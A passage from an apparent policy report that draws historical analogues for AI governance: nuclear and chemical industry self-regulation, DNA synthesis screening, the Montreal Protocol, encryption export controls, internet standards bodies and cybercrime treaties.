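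The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, adds legal force to INPO's oversight. In the mid-1980s INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel of industry peers condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

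American plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. How much INPO contributed is uncertain, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators lose money whenever a reactor stops. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that INPO is sometimes too trusting and that an industry-funded body has a conflict of interest. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten nearly all the way through part of the reactor's lid. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage.

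In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from many countries founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It too sends peers to inspect plants, but no international regulator can close a plant whose operator ignores them.

### Responsible Care and its results

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a code called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Nash, who compared such codes across American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

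Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and a member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

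In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that American factories have to report. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry.

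Members polluted more than comparable firms at the start and improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme helped hide poor performance. If outsiders cannot tell which members are making an effort, a heavy polluter can join to improve its reputation and change little.

But members may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That test was unlikely to detect an effect, because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore urged caution about concluding that Responsible Care slowed progress, but were more confident that it had not sped progress up. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

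In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades a company to join. Its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer test of whether membership reduces pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in air pollution per employee. In their final analysis, which included more plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%.

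The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion makes news and hurts the whole industry, while routine emissions attract less attention.

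From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members, but this seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. King was more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), citing signs that members had begun to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. The audits may have achieved so little because certifying good management does not by itself limit what a plant may emit.

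### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely send DNA sequences to companies that make the DNA for them. Somebody who has the genetic code of a dangerous virus still needs a way to make it, so these companies' orders are a useful place to look for misuse. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes from four earlier technologies that effective governance tends to focus on physical things, because information is much harder to control.

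Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, when the US government had issued no guidance specific to them, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Members compare each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, keep records and report suspicious orders to the authorities. Because dangerous germs share many genes with harmless relatives, an expert often has to review a match before the company can ship the order.

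The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's capacity, but this is the industry's own figure. Even if it is accurate, a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier. Screening takes time and money, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster, as in the restraint game.

Membership does not guarantee good screening either. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Critics replied that the buyer looked legitimate and that such fragments were legal to sell. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers issued a patch that caught most but not all of these proteins.

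From 2010, American guidance on screening DNA orders was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), written under President Biden's executive order on AI. It made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that screened. The NIH had also relied on funding conditions in 1976, and in both cases privately funded buyers were not covered and could still go elsewhere. Suppliers also vouched for their own compliance, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) blames for "dangerous gaps".

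In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. In September 2026 the government's page for it, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still said an update would follow once the new version was available. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the next steps as uncertain.

Pressure for a law has grown. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter of 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and test them with audits and fake orders, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American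 Biotech* explains. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an estimate for Britain that every £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. Any such figure depends heavily on guesses about how likely a rare attack is. A uniform rule can be justified without a precise figure, though, because it removes the advantage of suppliers that do not screen.

### Why the nuclear scheme is hard to copy

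King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO and proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can see what a company does and have no stake in protecting it. The later studies of certification suggest that an outside check is not enough unless a bad result has consequences, as it did at Peach Bottom, where the owner lost the use of its reactors.

The threat of regulation can lead companies to make voluntary commitments, then fade once they have made them. American electricity companies opposed federal rules on coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the government held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The National Commission, which describes this case, also describes a voluntary federal programme under which the largest investment banks assessed their own risks from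 2004. The programme's overseer ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The commission still recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling. It expected difficulties, because oil companies are more numerous and varied than nuclear utilities, use many different technologies and fear revealing them to rivals. Only 26 utilities ran American reactors in 2011, and they did not compete for customers as oil or chemical companies do. The commission also warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, but the industry set up its safety centre there in 2011.

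The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is relying more on the nuclear industry's own system of oversight while new companies hesitate to join it. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Several others said they might join later, and most have yet to build a reactor. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that contribute to a 38% cut in its routine inspection hours, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

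## The ozone treaties, 1985 to today

Voluntary codes did little to reduce the chemical industry's pollution, but a treaty ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), one of the industry's most successful families of products. CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. They do not burn or poison people, and from the 1930s they replaced refrigerants that did. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to cut CFCs by half, and its members later agreed to eliminate them. Members have now phased out 99.5% of all ozone-depleting substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

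### A hypothesis and differing national bans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it takes an oxygen atom from one, passes it on and then reacts with another. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs spread around the world no matter where people release them.

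The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The European Community instead capped its capacity to make the two main CFCs and cut their use in aerosols by 30%. The cap left room for growth because the Community's factories had spare capacity. World production fell for several years, then rose again as other uses expanded.

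These differing rules complicated the treaty talks that began in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban aerosols, while the Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing a rule it had already adopted, so its own proposal would have added almost nothing to its costs.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 left the dispute unresolved. Its members promised to cooperate on research, share information and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general commitments first and leaves specific rules to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas consider this kind of treaty for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*.

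### From the ozone hole to Montreal

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a hole. Its cause was still uncertain when diplomats met in Montreal in September 1987, and research aircraft were flying through it to collect evidence. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators did not take the hole into account. But it had alarmed the public and probably made delay harder to defend.

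The United States also had strong reasons to act. A government analysis of the period put the American cost of the Protocol at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the United States would gain more than $1 trillion even if it cut CFCs alone. These estimates depend on forecasts over many decades and on the value placed on a life, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the estimates were far off. Cutting CFCs was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Countries where few people yet owned a refrigerator had much less reason to join.

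### How the Protocol works

The Protocol controls how much of each group of chemicals a country produces and consumes. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so governments can count what passes through a few factories and ports instead of measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators. They weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. A tonne of CFC-12 counts as 1 tonne, and a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 of CFC-113 would have a weighted total of 1,400 tonnes. To halve that, it could give up the solvent entirely and cut CFC-12 by 300 tonnes, or choose another mix if that were cheaper.

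The first limits were too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. Governments tightened them twice within five years.

| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs required of rich countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

They could move this quickly because of a procedure called adjustment. Members try to agree by consensus on faster cuts to a chemical that the treaty already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The new schedule normally binds every member six months after the official notice, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. This power is strictly supranational,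 although in practice members have adjusted the schedules by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay each step by ten years. The original treaty, *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 1987), offered them technical assistance but little money. China and India refused to join on those terms. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

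Panels of experts review the science, the effects of ozone loss and the available substitutes at least every four years. The technology panel has included engineers from companies that used the chemicals. They could tell governments which uses could be given a deadline and which, such as asthma inhalers, needed an exemption.

### Why staying out stopped paying

From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also agreed to stop importing non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

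Suppose, using invented figures, that switching to substitutes would cost a country 6 more than it would gain from its own contribution to a healthier ozone layer. Its trade in CFCs and goods containing them is worth 20, spread evenly across the world market. If it joins the treaty, it loses this trade with non-members, and if it stays out, it loses this trade with members. The figures leave out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which it gets either way.

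| Members' share of the world market | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of joining** | 26 | 21 | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| **Cost of staying out** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Without trade restrictions, joining would cost 6 and staying out would cost nothing, however many others had joined. Trade restrictions make joining cost less than staying out once members hold more than 65% of the market. The Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so in this example every remaining country would have had a reason to join by the time it took effect. Barrett and Dannenberg built the same tipping point into their experiment.

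It is harder to say how much the trade restrictions achieved. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, apparently in part to protect that trade. But the Multilateral Fund began work at about the same time, and substitutes were getting cheaper. The threat of restrictions would also leave little evidence if it worked, because members would rarely have to carry it out.

### DuPont and the substitutes

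The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC maker, with about a quarter of production. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but for the next decade it argued that the evidence fell short. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. But in early March 1988 it told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

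Some European officials and companies suspected that DuPont already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. The commercial motive is plausible, since CFCs were cheap and made by many companies, while replacements would be more expensive and fewer firms could make them. DuPont also faced possible lawsuits and tighter rules at home, and those rules would have hurt it less if its foreign rivals had to follow similar ones.

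Regulation of CFCs came before commercial substitutes, although governments would probably have hesitated if no possible substitutes had been known. Chemists had known of promising compounds since the 1970s, but DuPont largely stopped its research around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that alternatives would take about five years and would sell only if rules or prices gave customers a reason to switch. After the Montreal Protocol, rival companies pooled their safety tests, and plants making HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and cars, opened from 1990. Electronics companies found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

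### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The Protocol has no inspectors. Governments report their own figures, and a committee reviews the countries that miss their targets. But anyone with the right instruments can check the reports against measurements of the air.

Developing countries had also promised to end CFC production by 2010, and by then reported output was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. They inferred this from the total in the atmosphere. The air held about 5.5 million tonnes, and sunlight destroyed about 105,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 65,000 tonnes. Old foam and cooling equipment leak CFC-11, but that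 leakage should have been shrinking, so someone was probably making more.

Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the extra CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and most of those it reached admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby narrowed down the source using stations in South Korea and Japan. CFC-11 readings there jumped when the wind came from eastern China, and the team used weather models to trace the polluted air mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase.

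China inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Two studies published in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The episode probably delayed ozone recovery only slightly because it ended quickly.

Success depended on having stations downwind, and much of the world has none. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members failed to agree on new stations, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make another refrigerant. On that, they only encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. The existing network is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring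 network shrinks* (2026).

### Ozone recovery and the Kigali Amendment

NOAA (2026) reported that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the continent. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). A single year's weather can therefore hide the long-term trend. NOAA estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

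If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the 2022 scientific assessment, and the full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. New research on chemical leaks and space debris suggests that recovery could take up to a decade longer, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The Protocol does not limit chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, and more of these are escaping than scientists expected.

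Replacing CFCs also created a climate problem, because the main long-term substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments extended the Protocol to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. Rich countries must cut them by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a group that includes India and the Gulf states has until 2047 to reach 85%. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members met their first targets. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

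By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Funding is a greater concern. An earlier allAfrica report says the treaty's technology panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The total is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate, though the secretariat calls it adequate.

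### Why climate change has been harder

The ozone treaties dealt with a few families of chemicals, made by a small number of companies that could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for much of their income. Trade restrictions are also harder to design for fossil fuels. Members of the Montreal Protocol could ban refrigerators containing CFCs, but they gave up on restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because they had no practical way to identify them. Nearly all traded goods are made with fossil fuels. The EU now charges importers of some goods for the carbon released in making them, and developing countries attacked that charge at the COP31 climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments there failed to agree on an overall pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026),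 in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. The climate talks need consensus because governments have never adopted a voting rule for them, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten its schedules if they fail to reach consensus.

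## Encryption and the internet in the 1990s and after

Software is harder to track than ozone-depleting chemicals, which came from a few factories whose output governments could count. Nobody can count the copies of a program, and a single copy can supply the world. In the 1990s the United States nevertheless tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It gave up most of that effort in 2000. Meanwhile, engineers and a private non-profit body set the internet's technical rules without a treaty, and governments wrote treaties on computer crime.

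### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1950 the United States and six European allies began coordinating limits on their sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It had 15 members by 1953 but no treaty and no power to enforce its decisions, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, which members considered at weekly meetings in Paris and any one of them could block.

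American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under a US law, countries that sold restricted goods could lose their aid, but the US never enforced this. CoCom continued after the aid ended, partly by granting more exceptions. The value of goods sold under these exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and American companies made about half the requests.

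CoCom's main weakness was its reliance on exporters to report their own sales, according to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a Cold War summary that the agency later released. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. It got the machines past the Japanese authorities by describing them as a simpler model.

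CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42. China is not a member. Members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and report some of their sales and refusals to one another. But each government alone decides whether to license an export, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. One member's objection could block another's sale under CoCom, but under Wassenaar it can block only changes to the lists.

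*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the lists. The European Union and a growing number of states then adopted their own controls on those items. The lists are still useful as a shared vocabulary, and Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, offered them to non-members as a free template.

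### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. It then opened talks in 1979 with universities, which accepted a limited security review of their work. Vermeer considers this arrangement an early success that faded as officials stopped consulting companies and researchers.

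The United States classed encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The department based its decisions largely on the length of the key, a string of ones and zeros. Each extra digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. The times below assume a machine that tries a billion keys a second. The source for the rules is the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

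| Key length | Time to try every key | US export policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | Generally allowed in the early 1990s |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | Allowed from late 1996 if the maker promised to add a way to recover keys; from 1998 without that promise |
| 128 bits | About 10 billion trillion years | Allowed to most buyers from January 2000, after a technical review |

Banks and some other users got better terms earlier, and embargoed countries were still excluded. The 56-bit limit was already out of date when the government relaxed it. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

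US export rules could also treat encryption code on a disk as a weapon even when they treated the same code in a book as a publication. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a textbook on cryptography. The State Department allowed free export of the book but restricted a disk containing the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of the code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the program legally.

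Karn and others argued that the licence rules violated the constitutional right to free speech. Courts disagreed about whether code was speech or a working device. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the government in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place.

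### The Clipper chip and the OECD guidelines

Officials were willing to allow strong encryption at home if the government could obtain a copy of the keys, an arrangement called key escrow. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two federal agencies, which would hand over both halves when investigators had legal authority to listen (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many that it would become the standard.

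Only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable. Critics did not trust the government with the keys, and companies disliked that the chip was expensive and had a single supplier. Criminals could use other encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues instead that the industry's warning about lost growth abroad was decisive, since foreign customers had little reason to buy products to which the US government held a key. The two accounts fit different stages of the dispute. The flaw Blaze found helped end one chip, but the government kept proposing key escrow for software, and the objection about foreign sales applied to every version.

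Key escrow would have needed international support, because customers who disliked it could buy from any country that did not require it. In early 1997 the United States asked the OECD to endorse the idea. The guidelines it adopted that March instead favoured users' freedom to choose their encryption, market-led development and privacy. Under them, governments "may" allow lawful access to keys or readable text, but should respect the other principles as far as possible. Kehl and colleagues describe this as a statement against key escrow, which is a little strong, since the text permits such access without recommending it. Still, the United States did not get the common rule it wanted. Greenspon counts the cryptography guidelines among the more limited successes of global governance.

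### Why the United States loosened its controls

American companies had to sell products with weaker encryption abroad or stay out of some markets, while foreign competitors sold products with strong encryption. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but a forecast made during the dispute is weak evidence of the real cost. Online shopping and banking were also making secure connections necessary, and several congressional committees had approved bills to relax the controls.

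The United States won tighter international rules for a while. In December 1998 Wassenaar's members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, removing an exemption for such software. But each member still made its own licensing decisions, so it could approve exports freely. In January 2000 the United States allowed exports of any key length to most buyers, and that October it eased the rules further for 23 countries, including the EU's members.

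Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users could still get it. The delay may have helped the NSA considerably, because most people use whatever protection comes with their software. The Economic Strategy Institute found that the controls had no discernible effect on national security, although outsiders could not know which messages the NSA had been able to read.

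### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

The rules also harmed Americans. Some companies could not afford to make separate versions for home and abroad, so they sold the weaker one everywhere. As in the California effect, companies extended a rule to all their customers, but this rule made the product less safe.

Websites had to work with both American browsers that had strong encryption and "export-grade" browsers that had weaker encryption, so designers built both options into the software that secures web connections. When the rules changed, many operators left the weak option in place. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, and in May another called Logjam. Both flaws let an attacker who could intercept a connection force it to use export-grade encryption, even when the browser and the website both supported something stronger. Logjam affected about 8% of the million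 most popular secure websites. Browser makers and website operators fixed the flaws by removing or refusing the old option, fifteen years after most of the controls had ended.

The problem extended beyond the web. Vermeer notes that researchers in 2023 linked export-grade encryption to vulnerabilities in TETRA, a radio standard used by emergency services in many countries. Products that companies designed to comply with an export rule can remain in use after a government repeals it.

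### How engineers write the internet's standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes most of the technical standards that let different networks exchange data. It has no formal membership, so anyone can join a working group's mailing list, propose a draft and criticise other people's. The group's chair looks for "rough consensus", which requires the group to answer serious objections but does not give any one person a veto. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without counting votes. A steering group reviews the result and invites wider comment before the IETF publishes it. To reach the highest level, a standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together.

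Companies follow these standards voluntarily because a product that cannot communicate with the rest of the internet is worth little, as in the cable game. The IETF can also refuse government requests. Vermeer recounts that it rejected an American request to change its protocols to help with lawful surveillance, on the grounds that this would harm security and privacy.

Coordination works less well when a new standard is useful only after others have adopted it. In 1995 the IETF first published IPv6, which provides vastly more internet addresses than the older system. The two do not work together directly, so a network that switched early still had to run both. Three decades later, only about half of Google's users connected through IPv6. The IETF could not fund the change or withhold any benefit from networks that delayed.

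### ICANN and the end of US oversight

Internet names need more central control than most technical standards, because two organisations cannot both own the same address. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the "root", the master list of endings such as .com and .fr. Companies, technical experts, users and others negotiate its policies, and governments advise. ICANN makes many of its rules binding through contracts. A company that wants to run an ending such as .shop, or sell names directly under it, must accept ICANN's terms and can lose the right to do so if it breaks them. Operators of national endings have more freedom.

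The US Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and approved each change to the root. Other governments disliked one country having this role, and Edward Snowden's disclosures of NSA surveillance in 2013 increased the pressure on the United States to give it up. In March 2014 the department announced that it would end its oversight, provided that governments did not lead the arrangement that replaced it. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN's participants gained powers to reject its budget and remove its board.

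ICANN remains subject to American law, so the change did not make it fully independent of the United States. But it has resisted at least one political request. In February 2022 Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's .ru ending, and ICANN refused a few days later, saying its role was to keep the internet working.

Some governments wanted the ITU, the telegraph union's successor and now a UN agency, to take over more of this work. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments an equal right to manage internet names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but the final treaty still addressed spam and network security, and an attached resolution encouraged a larger role for the ITU. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference. The United States, Britain, Japan and most of the EU did not. A vote at the ITU could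 not change how the internet was run, because the network operators and engineers worked outside the ITU and had no reason to follow its decisions.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

Private standards bodies cannot arrest a thief or compel a foreign company to hand over evidence, so governments turned to treaties that target what people do with software rather than trying to contain the software. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the Budapest Convention in November 2001. It took effect in July 2004 and lists crimes that each member must include in its law, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. These include online fraud and breaking into computers. Members must also be able to preserve data quickly, before a company deletes it, and help with one another's investigations.

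Countries outside Europe can join the Convention on Cybercrime. It had 82 parties by 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A newer protocol, meant to speed up access to electronic evidence, had 48 signatories but only four of the five ratifications it needed to take effect.

Russia never joined. It objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, without asking that country's government. Russia instead proposed a UN treaty and asked for it to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", but got a narrower text on crimes such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

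Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that the UN General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and that 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The United States had not signed, and Russia planned to ratify with reservations.

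The main objection is that governments can use the convention to request electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime has nothing to do with hacking. Critics fear that repressive governments will use it to pursue journalists and opponents. Supporters reply that a country may refuse such requests and that evidence of much ordinary crime is now stored on foreign servers.

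Governments can also ratify the UN cybercrime convention without accepting all of it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam as the first to ratify, and none of the three accepts the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and sharing intimate images without consent, citing Islamic law and its national legislation and values.

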